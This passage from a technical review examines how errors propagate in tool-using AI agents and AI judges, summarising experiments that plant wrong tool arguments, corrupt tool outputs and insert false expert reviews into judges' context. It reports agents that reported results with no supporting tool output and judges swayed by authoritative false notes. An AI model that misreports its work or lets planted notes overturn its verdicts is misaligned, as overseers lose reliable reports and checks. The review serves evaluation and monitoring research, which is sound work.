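*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that errors earlier in a long written answer lowered later accuracy, and so did greater length when the share of correct text stayed the same. The correctness of the whole earlier answer had about twice the effect of the correctness of its last ten items. If the same is true of judges, correcting only their latest findings would leave much of the problem.

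A single accuracy figure can hide which ability is failing. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records and separately scored how well each answer counted the records, processed the current one and recognised any code the model had seen before. The model never miscounted in 20 runs (8,000 steps), and its accuracy on the current record changed little. But the chance of a first error in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

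Later steps had more earlier codes to remember and to confuse with new ones, so that increase does not mean that the same judgement became harder with time. When a code had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. Repeats from 150 and 300 steps earlier could occur only in the second half, and the model missed 28 of those 160. It also mistook 39 new codes for old ones in the second half, compared with one in the first.

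By contrast, adding irrelevant text before each record made the model miscount in all 20 runs, while its accuracy on the current record showed no clear change. The text made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100. A list of codes already seen, which was relevant to the task, disrupted the count even more. A judge that keeps a tally of unmet criteria in its context could have the same problem when tool outputs arrive between checks, even if it reads each output correctly.

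Serval also planted an error by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. Each later step correctly updated an incorrect count, so these steps would have perfect turn accuracy by Sinha and colleagues' measure. An error can therefore persist without any self-conditioning, and a developer who measures only the accuracy of each update will miss it.

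These experiments used a small model without thinking. Today's best models are far more capable, but length still affects their performance on at least some tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that simulates events in a 3D world. Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra both scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran in the Codex command-line program, so the decline depends on the harness as well as the model. Comparing short and long tasks doesn't isolate the effect of length, since a simulation with 13 linked events may be harder in other ways.

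Error-free histories also call for caution, because the running-total task has no environment outside the conversation where an error could persist. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied task-doing agents that had saved a wrong value in a grid. In one condition, the researchers changed the record to show that the agent had saved the right value, but left the grid unchanged. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then got 44% of the next target values right, compared with 50% with the original record. With a truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value, the figure was 66%, compared with 51% with a neutral note.

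A judge usually doesn't change the work it evaluates, but it may save its findings in a file or database. If a harness removes a wrong finding from the conversation but not from the saved results, the judge has less reason to correct the saved copy.

### Chains that succeed more often than predicted

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the product formula. The researchers gave 19 models jobs that involved calling online services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models did not judge anyone else's work. They attempted each subtask both alone and as part of a chain of up to 20, so the researchers could multiply the separate success rates and compare the product with performance on the full chain.

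| Models and chain length | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 models, 2 parts | 84% | 84% |
| All 19 models, 20 parts | 41.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5, 20 parts | 35% | 72.7% |

The prediction for GPT-5.5 is its average success rate on single subtasks, 94.9%, raised to the power of 20. This calculation ignores differences between the simulated environments, which Wan and colleagues call worlds. The figures for all models account for these differences by using a separate success rate for each model in each world, and the gap between predicted and observed success remains. GPT-5.5's observed rate is imprecise because it comes from only 11 worlds, but its entire 90% confidence interval (45.5% to 90.9%) lies above the prediction.

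Wan and colleagues give two explanations, one of which is an artifact of grading. A chain passes if the final answer and final state are correct, along with any earlier states that later parts depend on. The agent receives one condensed goal and doesn't have to repeat every intermediate check. In successful runs on the 20-part chains (excluding two worlds discussed below), the median number of tool calls was 14, fewer than one per part, so a chain may need well under 20 steps. For example, six independent parts, each with 94.9% accuracy, would give 73% success, almost exactly GPT-5.5's rate.

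The other explanation is that success is correlated within a run. A model that handles the early parts of a world tends to handle the later ones, so failures cluster in a few runs. As in the earlier example of checks that always fail together, this raises the chance that a whole chain succeeds. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Grading every part of every chain would help separate them.

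The excluded chains suggest that grading matters a good deal. Of the 226 chain tasks, 18 were never passed by any model, and 17 of those came from two worlds in which the grader checked steps in the middle of the chain. The figures for all models at 20 parts leave out both worlds, and including them would lower observed success from 74.4% to 60.9%. The low scores in these worlds may be partly unfair, because the grader checked some requirements that the instructions did not state. But the remaining chains are the ones that allowed agents to skip the most.

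Failures were also spread unevenly along the chains. Of the 219 failed runs in the remaining worlds, 169 passed every check on the state of the system and failed only on the answer they delivered. Two worlds accounted for 167 of these 169 runs. Wan and colleagues conclude that a longer chain mainly gives an agent more chances to encounter the one part it can't do.

Correlated success probably applies to judges as well, since a judge that understands a project's structure will find many of its checks easier. Selective grading applies only to some judges, such as one that rejects a program after finding a single decisive fault and doesn't need its other findings to be correct. A judge that must confirm 20 requirements before it passes a program has to be right about all of them, so the result from *APIFlow-Bench* is poor evidence that long checklists are safe. The lower-than-predicted success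 in *Beyond pass@1* shows that predictions can also be too high.

### Judging longer traces

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to label every step in recorded traces of tool-using agents as helpful, neutral or harmful. Human experts had labelled the same 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces. The models read each complete trace and labelled it in one response without using tools, so they were packet readers, not agent-style judges. The experiment therefore shows how the length of the judged work affects a judge, but not what happens when the judge itself takes more steps.

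The researchers measured how often a model's step labels agreed with the experts' labels, and how often it correctly identified the first harmful step or the absence of one. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking, scored 81.6% on the first measure and 65.8% on the second. On the longest quarter of traces in each dataset, scores fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points on the first measure and 10.8 to 21.7 points on the second, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was relatively stable with thinking but declined substantially without it.

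First-error detection may fall further partly because it is a stricter test. A longer trace has more steps where the first error could be, and a model gets no credit for being off by one step. Missing one error can also lead a model to mislabel many steps, because the experts marked every later step that depended on an error as harmful until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. A model may get three labels wrong if it misses an error that affects two later steps, and eleven if the error affects ten.

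These falls can't be attributed to length alone, because the longer traces differ from the shorter ones in other ways. The table shows the average number of steps in failed and successful traces, and the share of those steps that the experts marked as harmful.

| Task type | Failed: steps | Failed: harmful | Successful: steps | Successful: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts | 5.2 | 64.6% | 2.7 | 14.0% |
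| Web research | 7.8 | 62.6% | 4.0 | 12.4% |
| Customer service | 15.8 | 48.0% | 12.6 | 8.0% |
| Multi-turn tool use | 9.6 | 31.9% | 11.5 | 3.8% |

Failed traces are longer than successful ones in three of the four task types, because hard tasks need more steps and an agent in trouble often keeps trying. The tool-use test is the exception because it ends a round as soon as the agent stops calling tools.

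A higher share of harmful steps can lower a judge's score even if the length of the trace has no effect. Fan and colleagues found that models favour the "helpful" label. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of helpful steps and 60% of harmful ones, whatever the length of the trace. It would label 84% of all steps correctly if 20% were harmful, but only 75% if half were.

### Giving a judge more steps

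Shi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the number of steps a judge takes. They ran tool-using judges based on DeepSeek-V3.2 on several kinds of task and varied the maximum number of turns each judge could use, keeping the cases the same so that difficulty didn't change. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high when a judge accepts most of the good work and most of what it accepts is good. F1 rose with the turn limit in every kind of task they tried, and most of the gain came from raising low limits. Judges of documents and slide presentations improved the most.

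More steps can make a judge more accurate, even though each step is another chance to make a mistake. A judge that has to stop after a few turns may never reach the relevant file, and at that stage new evidence is worth the added risk. The gains shrank as the limit on turns rose. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge keeps going after it has enough evidence, because a higher limit allows more steps but doesn't require them.

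DeepSeek-V3.2's wrong verdicts came far more often from misreading what a tool returned, or reasoning badly from correct evidence, than from failing to call a tool. Missing tool calls accounted for at most 27% of its errors in any task type, with or without thinking. Extra turns help with the more common errors only if the judge uses them to question its earlier conclusions.

More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5-mini's average F1 was 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 77.3 without thinking and 77.1 with it, but the effect varied by task. Thinking raised its score on spreadsheets by about 7 points and lowered it on file tasks by about 4. Some of these differences may be noise, because the spreadsheet set has only 38 traces. Still, the results provide no evidence that the large benefit of thinking in the running-total task carries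 over to judging.

### Separating length from difficulty

Successful attempts at computer tasks usually take fewer steps than failed ones, so a judge could do well by rejecting anything long. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues included long successes and short failures among the traces to be judged. This removes length as a misleading clue, but it doesn't make long and short traces equally hard to judge.

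Building long cases from the same parts as short ones gives more control. Wan and colleagues kept the environment, tools and difficulty labels the same as their chains grew. But each added part changed the last subtask, and a chain that ended on an awkward one could do worse than a longer chain, so they relied on the overall trend rather than differences between particular lengths. Serval's comparison of repeats at the same distance, early and late in a run, is cleaner because the judgement stays the same.

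A developer could run a similar test on an agent-style judge by taking a program with 20 unrelated criteria and having the judge check them in a different random order on each run. Every criterion would come early in some runs and late in others, so differences in difficulty could not explain a drop in accuracy on later criteria. In some runs, the developer could also replace the judge's earlier findings with correct ones of about the same length. If accuracy on late criteria improved, the judge's earlier errors had caused part of the drop, and any drop that remained would come from the longer context.

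Neither Fan and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues ran this test. It also requires criteria that are unrelated. In the running example, moving the loader check to the end would change both the order of the steps and what the judge knew when it checked the training and the results.

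## Experiments that plant an early error

Planting an error gives the clearest evidence on whether early errors cause later ones. In experiments on agents that do tasks, a single planted error often spoils the final answer, and agents miss many errors they aren't warned about. The closest experiments on judges plant a false statement in the material the judge receives, rather than among the judge's own findings.

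### Why planting an error can show cause

Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. A hard task could explain this pattern without one error causing another, as it could for any cluster of errors in ordinary records.

The earlier mixture of easy and hard projects, with 1% and 10% chances of error per step, shows how misleading this can be. Although no error affects another, the chance of an error at the second step is 9.2% after a first-step error and 5.3% after a correct first step. The chances differ only because a project with a first-step error is probably a hard one.

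Planting an error removes this problem, because the experimenter decides where the error occurs. In a paired design, the same model attempts each task twice, once with the planted error and once without. Let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if the run of task $i$ with the planted error ends in a wrong answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y_i(0)$ be the same for the clean run. The average effect over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr)=\frac{b-c}{n},$$

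where $b$ counts the pairs that are wrong only with the planted error and $c$ those that are wrong only without it. Subtracting $c$ matters because a model may answer the same task differently on two runs. If the planted error had no effect, $b$ and $c$ would be about equal.

These experiments measure what an error does once it occurs, but not how often agents make it. Whatever causes an agent to make an error naturally could also affect later steps, and a planted error lacks that cause.

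### One wrong argument in the first tool call

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, applied this design to agents that handled calendar, weather, medical and retail requests with simulated tools. After the agent wrote its first tool call, Gurram's software replaced one argument with a wrong value that the tool would still accept. A weather request might name the wrong city, for example. The agent then received a correct reply to the wrong request, just as the judge in the running example received the true contents of the wrong file.

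A fixed program, the validator, graded each run. It checked which tools the agent called, which arguments the tools received, the resulting state, and whether the correct tool output supported the values in the answer.

Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5).

| | Right with planted error | Wrong with planted error |
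|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 230 | 286 |
| Wrong without it | 47 | 522 |

The effect is $(286-47)/1085$. Of the 516 tasks that agents got right without the planted error, they got 55.4% wrong with it.

This average includes many runs in which the planted error could not change the result. In 351 pairs, neither run executed any tool, and the validator marked every answer wrong. Gurram therefore also reports on the 376 pairs in which the run with the planted error executed at least one call and no call failed the format check. In these pairs, the share of wrong answers rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%.

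The larger figure describes those runs but doesn't estimate a causal effect, because whether a pair belongs to the subset depends on what happened after the error was planted. A pair would drop out if the agent noticed an odd result and retried with a malformed call, but would stay in if the agent carried on. The clean runs didn't have to meet the same condition. Their low error rate also shows that the subset contains easier tasks, more capable models or both. The 22-point figure isn't subject to this selection.

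According to the validator's codes, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument in 157 of the 286 pairs that went wrong. In 152 of those, the agent's own arguments were all correct, and only the planted one was wrong. In the other pairs, agents mostly left the task incomplete (48), refused it (39) or reported a result without any tool output to support it (27).

Gurram reports that agents rarely recover, meaning that they rarely notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly. The subset contains 277 tasks that agents got right without the planted error. They still got 91 of these right with it, so at most about a third of these runs can have ended in full recovery.

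The validator fails a run for a wrong argument even if the answer is sound, which may make the effect partly automatic. But in 135 of the 157 cases, the answer also contained values that the correct tool output did not support. Counting the other 22 as right would reduce the overall effect only to about 20 points.

### Two models that only seemed robust

The effect was large in five models and close to zero in two.

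| Model | Pairs | Wrong without planted error | Wrong with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 175 | 53.1% | 89.1% | +36.0 |
| o3-mini | 35 | 22.9% | 57.1% | +34.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 175 | 42.3% | 75.4% | +33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 175 | 29.7% | 62.3% | +32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 175 | 33.7% | 58.3% | +24.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 175 | 66.9% | 69.7% | +2.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 175 | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.6 |

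Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tools in 165 of its 175 runs with the planted error. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. GPT-4o-mini ran no tools in 95 of its runs and wrote at least one malformed call in 79, partly because the harness didn't show models the format the tools required. When Gurram supplied the format, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

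So these two models looked robust because the planted error hardly ever reached them, not because they resisted it. A judge that seldom opens files would look just as robust in a test that corrupted its tool output, so a developer running such a test should first check that the judge uses its tools.

Gurram used models that are all several generations old, simulated the tools, ran each model only once on each task per condition, and planted errors only in the first call. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to how a current judge would behave. The finding most likely to carry over is that checking a call's format does not catch a wrong argument in the correct format.

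### How the choice of grader hid the effect

Gurram also had an ensemble of three language-model judges grade the same 1,085 pairs. By their verdicts, the share of wrong answers rose only from 67.2% to 69.7%. The 2.5-point difference has a confidence interval of −0.2 to 5.6, so on this evidence alone the planted error might have had no effect.

The ensemble judged answers against reference texts that described the task instead of giving the answer. For example, a reference might say to look up tomorrow's temperature in Paris without stating the temperature. A judge with only this text can't tell a right figure from a wrong one. The ensemble rejected about two-thirds of answers even without the planted error, so the error could change few verdicts. A simple word match did even worse, finding 3.2 points *fewer* wrong answers with the planted error, since an answer about the wrong city can share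 many words with the reference.

Human graders had trouble with the same references. The validator disagreed with the majority of three annotators in 18 cases. The correct tool output supported the validator in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none.

The language-model judges in this comparison only read the packet they were given. An agent-style judge could have repeated the call and compared the results, as long as it took the city from the user's request instead of the corrupted call. Researchers who study how errors spread through judges face the same measurement problem. They need to know the true state of the work for each finding, because relying on a second AI judge's opinion could hide most of the effect.

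Earlier versions of Gurram's study reported how often errors propagated, but those figures could mislead because the scoring of a propagated error already took into account whether the final answer was wrong. Gurram withdrew them in the November 2026 version and replaced them with the paired comparison.

### Errors that arrive without a warning

Gurram corrupted the agent's requests, whereas Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, corrupted what the tools returned. Wang and colleagues take the detection rates they cite from this study. It tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 multi-step tasks, in 1,920 trials. In four-fifths of the trials, the software was set to plant one fault, typically around the third tool call. A timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter produced an explicit error. The fourth kind of fault returned a wrong value in the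 correct format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

A separate model, which was not told whether a trial contained a fault, then read the agent's next message and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Its labels matched a human's in 86% of the cases both labeled.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
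| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

Agents often reported a problem when there was none (last row), which makes the middle row less reassuring. If these rates are used for $d$ and $f$ in the earlier recheck formula, with the other assumed rates unchanged ($c = 0.8$, $h = 0.3$), the break-even point rises from about 3% to about 15%. Below that point, a recheck does more harm than good. The comparison is rough because a passing remark is not a deliberate recheck.

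Telling agents to check their results made no measurable difference to how often they detected wrong values. When Kraishan told two Claude models to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected, detection went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A short warning did help in an earlier experiment that Kraishan discusses, but those models only had to accept or reject a single output. Wrong values may be harder to notice in the middle of a longer task, such as a judge's multi-step verification.

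Reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 points. They changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, but recovered no more often. The gap in noticing was clearest in the Qwen pair. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that reasoning models' resistance to their own earlier errors may not extend to wrong values from a tool.

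The wrong values seemed to do little lasting damage to the environment, such as the files or bookings that the agent left behind. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a clean run, while two clean runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. But Kraishan points out that a wrong value which the agent only reads can change its report without changing the environment. A judge mostly reads, and its users need its report, so comparing final environments could miss most of the harm.

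### Whether contrary evidence came in time

An agent that follows a planted error may not have seen any evidence against it yet, or may have ignored evidence it had already seen. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by recording when contrary evidence first appeared and when the agent first used the affected fact. In one of its faults, an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves it as it was. An agent may tell the customer that the flight has changed before reading the reservation, or may make the same false claim after reading that the reservation is unchanged.

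He and colleagues studied 1,191 runs with planted faults. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the false fact and also saw evidence against it, but only 17 of these agents saw the evidence before they first used the fact. A test that counted all 44 as failures to heed evidence would be wrong about the other 27. The remedies also differ, since agents that see the evidence too late need to check sooner, while those that disregard it need to weigh evidence better.

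He and colleagues also require that the evidence refute the error, given what the agent has seen so far. If the judge in the running example opened the current loader, it would know only that the project contains two loaders, one of them empty. To refute its note, it would also have to find out which one the training script uses.

### False statements given to a judge

No published experiment appears to have planted an error in an agent-style judge's own tool output, notes or intermediate verdicts and then measured the effect on its final verdict. The experiments described earlier manipulated the error histories of models that were doing tasks rather than judging, and the fault suite for the judge system Sauron plants faults in the work being judged. A developer could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by stopping a judge after its first finding, giving one copy a false note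 and another a correct note of the same length, and comparing what the two copies find afterwards.

The nearest substitute is an experiment in which Brown and colleagues added a false expert review to the starting context of tool-using judges. Each judge assessed every piece of work three times with the review and three times without it, and the majority verdict from each set of three was used. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges without the review, at 76.3%. When a false review contradicted each of its correct verdicts, its accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 74.7% to 66.8%. A judge's accuracy under normal conditions is evidently a poor predictor of how well it resists false information.

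On four of the five datasets, a note falsely claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than one falsely claiming success. If false findings work the same way, a false early "not met" would do more damage than a false early "met", even before any rule combines the verdicts.

Brown and colleagues also varied the note's wording. They showed Sonnet 4.6 a failed run with a list of error types, and counted the types it marked as present with the note but not without it.

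| Wording of the note | Extra error types marked |
|---|---|
| Source: a domain expert | 80% |
| Source: an earlier AI judge | 38% |
| Certainty: "definitely" | 62% |
| Certainty: "possibly" | 22% |
| States that the errors are present | 65% |
| Flags the errors and asks for a check | 22% |

A judge's notes to itself vary in the same ways. "Loader is an empty shell" is a plain assertion, while "the backup loader is empty, check for another copy" includes an instruction to check. These results suggest that the second would do less damage if the judge had opened the wrong file. That is a guess until someone tests it on a judge's own notes, which a judge may trust more or less than an outsider's. Position may also matter, since the planted note had about half the effect when it appeared partway through the recording under evaluation instead of in the judge's instructions.

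Some statements seem to have no effect on judges. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether an agent's own closing message makes a judge more likely to accept a patch (a proposed code change) that failed the project's tests. Three judges assessed patches from 21 coding agents on 100 issues. Each judge saw every patch in three versions: alone, with the agent's message about it, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The table compares the first two versions for the failed patches.

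| Judge | Change in acceptance of failed patches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 points | −4.16 to +0.99 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 points | −2.84 to +1.67 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 points | −1.83 to +3.51 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and the intervals make an average rise of more than about 3.5 points unlikely. The unrelated message made no detectable difference either.

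Li's result doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues. Their note claimed an expert's authority and always opposed the verdict the judge would otherwise have given. A coding agent's account of its own work has no special authority and may agree with that verdict. Li's judges were also packet readers, so the message could not influence which files they opened or when they stopped looking. The result is reassuring about one kind of text in a judge's packet, but it doesn't show that an agent-style judge would recover from a false finding.

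When Li sent the judges the same patches again with nothing added, between 8% and 12% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. A test that only counted changed verdicts after adding a false note would therefore find an effect even if the note did nothing, so the paired calculation subtracts the changes in the other direction.

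## Component tests of judge agents that reuse earlier findings

In a component test, developers run the same judge with one part added or removed and compare the results. Two such tests offer evidence on whether reusing earlier results makes a judge perform worse. In 2024, researchers gave a judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, and its agreement with human graders fell slightly. In 2026, another team let a judge reuse checked evidence across criteria, and it did no worse than when it started afresh for each one. Both effects are small enough to be due to chance, and neither team traced wrong verdicts back to earlier mistakes.

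### A judge with and without a memory

Zhuge and colleagues tested their judge on DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements, many of which depend on others. Three coding systems (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands), all running on GPT-4o, had 30 minutes for each task. Three experts graded the work separately, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The judge's agreement rate is the share of requirements on which its verdict matches that consensus.

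The researchers designed eight modules and added them one at a time, using only the work of OpenHands.

| Module added | What it does | Agreement with humans | Matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Decides whether a requirement is met | 65.03% | 238 |
| Graph | Maps the project's files and their links | 75.95% | 278 |
| Read | Opens files | 82.24% | 301 |
| Locate | Picks the files that a requirement refers to | 90.44% | 331 |
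| Search | Finds related pieces of code | 86.06% | 315 |
| Retrieve | Extracts relevant parts of the coding agent's trace | 90.16% | 330 |
| Planning | Chooses the judge's next actions | 88.52% | 324 |
| Memory | Supplies the judge's earlier verdicts | 87.97% | 322 |

The counts in the last column follow from the percentages, which fit a total of 366 requirements slightly better than the stated 365.

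Adding memory reduced the judge's matching verdicts by about two compared with the planning row, or by about eight compared with the retrieve row. Zhuge and colleagues removed any module that caused a significant drop before adding the next one, so the right comparison depends on whether planning was still in place when they tested memory. They clearly removed search, but it is unclear whether they kept planning.

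Either loss could be due to chance. When Li sent patch judges the same material twice, 8% to 12% of their verdicts changed. If 8% of this judge's verdicts (about 29) changed between runs, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, a net change of about five verdicts in either direction would be typical. A loss of two is well within that range, and a loss of eight is not far outside it. The comparison is rough because Li's judges only read a packet, but the memory test has just one published figure for each version of the judge, so its own variation between runs can't be calculated.

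### Two explanations for the drop

In their main text, Zhuge and colleagues say that memory harmed the judge's performance through a "chain of errors" among its verdicts. In an appendix, they report only that memory brought no improvement, and they suspect that once the judge had found one requirement met, it became too willing to accept the requirements linked to it.

A chain of errors requires an earlier mistake, but a judge that is too willing to accept can go wrong even when its earlier findings are correct. In the running example, a judge might correctly find that the loader works and then accept the training script without opening it. If the script is faulty, the correct finding has led to a new error. Better checking of earlier verdicts would break a chain of errors but would not prevent this kind of error.

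To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to compare the judge's later errors after wrong "met" verdicts with those after correct ones, but they published no error-by-error trace. In their survey, You and colleagues are rightly cautious, describing the memory module as having limited benefit and "possible error propagation".

The drop may also not be specific to earlier verdicts. Adding the search module, which supplied no earlier verdicts, also reduced the number of matching verdicts by 16. Zhuge and colleagues suggest that the judge is sensitive to noise. If so, a list of past verdicts may have caused the drop simply by adding text.

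The suspected tendency of judge agents to accept claims when they reuse earlier findings resembles the halo effect, in which a rater's good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time by default to avoid this effect. But *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no credible evidence that language models grading essays show a stronger halo effect than trained human graders when both use the same scoring scheme, and it left the question open. Neither paper's judges gathered evidence with tools.

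### Mistakes that a later step cannot bypass

Dropping memory did not stop early mistakes from affecting later steps. For each requirement, the locate module still chooses files, the read module opens them, and the ask module decides from what it receives. If the locate module chose the backup copy of the loader, the ask module could not open the current one.

This is an example of upstream lock-in, which can also begin with a flawed rubric or extraction. GEMA-Score, a system cited by You and colleagues, extracts clinical entities from a medical report, and its scoring steps must work from those entities. If the extraction misses a tumour, careful scoring afterwards won't recover it. A fixed sequence does, however, let a developer trace a verdict back through each intermediate product.

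A bad choice by the locate module is locked in for only one requirement, because the module chooses again for the next. A wrong verdict in memory can affect any later requirement, although a judge with access to the files can still check it. A shared rubric or extraction carries both risks, because many verdicts depend on it and no later step can replace it.

The component test also shows why developers accept some lock-in. The locate module raised the number of matching verdicts from 301 to 331, so it must have sent the judge to the right files far more often than to the wrong ones.

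### How scoring spreads a wrong verdict

As noted earlier, an error can also spread without influencing the judge, through the score that takes dependencies into account.

One DevAI task asks for a program that recognises emotions in speech. It has seven requirements:

- load the dataset
- clean the audio
- extract features from it
- implement the model
- save the accuracy
- plot the errors
- build a web interface

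All the other requirements except the one for the model depend, directly or indirectly, on loading the dataset. If the work meets all seven requirements, a false "not met" for the dataset therefore removes credit for six of them.

A false "met" can do as much damage. Suppose the program doesn't load the right dataset but meets the other six requirements when they are considered on their own. The human graders would give credit only for the model. A judge that wrongly accepts the dataset would give credit for all seven.

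The table compares the judge with the human consensus when it had no access to the coding agents' traces. Differences are in percentage points.

| System judged | Met, each on its own (humans) | Judge's difference | Met, with dependencies (humans) | Judge's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | +8.2 | 29.0% | +10.9 |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | −0.3 | 28.7% | −2.2 |
| MetaGPT | 22.1% | +3.3 | 6.6% | −0.8 |

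Taking dependencies between requirements into account increased the judge's deviation for GPT-Pilot and OpenHands and reduced it for MetaGPT. For GPT-Pilot, the judge's relative overestimate rose from 18% to 38%. One would expect this if the judge had wrongly marked as met some requirements that others depended on.

For OpenHands, the judge disagreed with the humans on about 35 requirements, but their totals differed by only one because false acceptances and false rejections almost cancelled out. When dependencies were counted, the difference grew to about eight because mistakes about different requirements no longer had equal weight. For MetaGPT, the humans gave credit for only about 24 requirements once dependencies were counted, so the judge had little credit to remove.

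When Zhuge and colleagues also gave the judge the coding agents' traces, its scores were within 1.7 points of the human scores on both measures for all three systems. With the traces, dependencies made almost no difference for GPT-Pilot and OpenHands. How much a scoring rule distorts the result evidently depends on how many errors the judge makes and which requirements they affect.

### How many criteria should share a session

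Newer judges have outperformed Zhuge and colleagues' judge. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own judge, Gandalf, on investment-banking work. With the same underlying model, Zhuge and colleagues' judge gave wrong verdicts on 18.5% of criteria and Gandalf on 9.2%. Because these comparisons cover whole systems, they don't show which part made the difference.

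Gandalf is a judge agent that works in a copy of the environment the judged agent used, with a terminal and a file editor. It decides which files to open and which checks to run. One session can cover many criteria, so the judge doesn't have to reopen the same spreadsheet for each one. During that session, the judge may assess later criteria with its earlier readings and conclusions in context.

Dücker and colleagues varied the number of criteria per session, using Gemini 3 Flash on 24 tasks with 2,464 criteria in total. Their F1 score treats "not met" as the result to detect, so it is high when the judge catches most unmet criteria and is usually right when it marks one as unmet.

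| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost of judging all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Accuracy was highest in sessions with 16 criteria and slightly lower in those with four. If early mistakes often spread to later criteria, we would expect the smallest sessions to be the most accurate. However, none of the differences is large, and the researchers report no confidence intervals for them.

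The decline above 16 criteria is consistent with errors spreading, but also with a lack of time. In Gandalf's banking setup, the time limit for a session was capped at 29 minutes, so a judge with 64 criteria had no more time than a judge with eight. A longer context could also have caused the decline without any earlier error.

Another comparison suggests that very long sessions needn't do much harm. RewardKit, a similar judge from another team, graded each full rubric (median 104 criteria) in one session, while Gandalf split the same rubrics between two sessions. Dücker and colleagues found no detectable difference in F1 with three of the four models, and Gandalf was ahead by 0.012 with GPT-5.4. The judges also differ in other ways, including their prompts and how they run tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of session length.

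### Checking a finding before sharing it

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a judge developed at the company Scale AI. Sauron shares evidence between criteria only after checking it.

A small model first sorts criteria that probably need the same evidence into groups of up to 12. For each group, an agent called the investigator searches the final files and data and the judged agent's trace in a single session. It must submit each finding with the exact location of its source. A separate verifier then retrieves the source and compares it with the finding. Software checks exact findings, such as a stored number. A separate model call checks findings that need interpretation, and it receives only the finding and the cited source, not the investigator's reasoning.

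Findings that pass go into a store that every criterion in the group can use. The verifier returns those that fail and gives a reason. Finally, the investigator proposes a verdict for each criterion, and a component called the finalizer accepts it only if checked findings support it.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The assistant replies that it has done so. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data that the assistant retrieved. Sauron handles it as follows:

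1. The investigator reads the saved report and finds a total of $1,147.
2. It searches the assistant's trace and finds that the account data gave $1,832.48.
3. It submits both findings with their locations, and the verifier confirms each against its source.
4. The investigator proposes "not met", and the finalizer accepts because the two checked amounts differ.

Another criterion in the same group requires the assistant to check the Chase bank account before reporting the total. The investigator reuses the account lookup from step 2, confirms that it came before the report, and proposes "met". The lookup has now contributed to opposite verdicts on two criteria. A judge that remembered only "Amazon total: not met" would have no useful information about the Chase criterion and might be biased against it.

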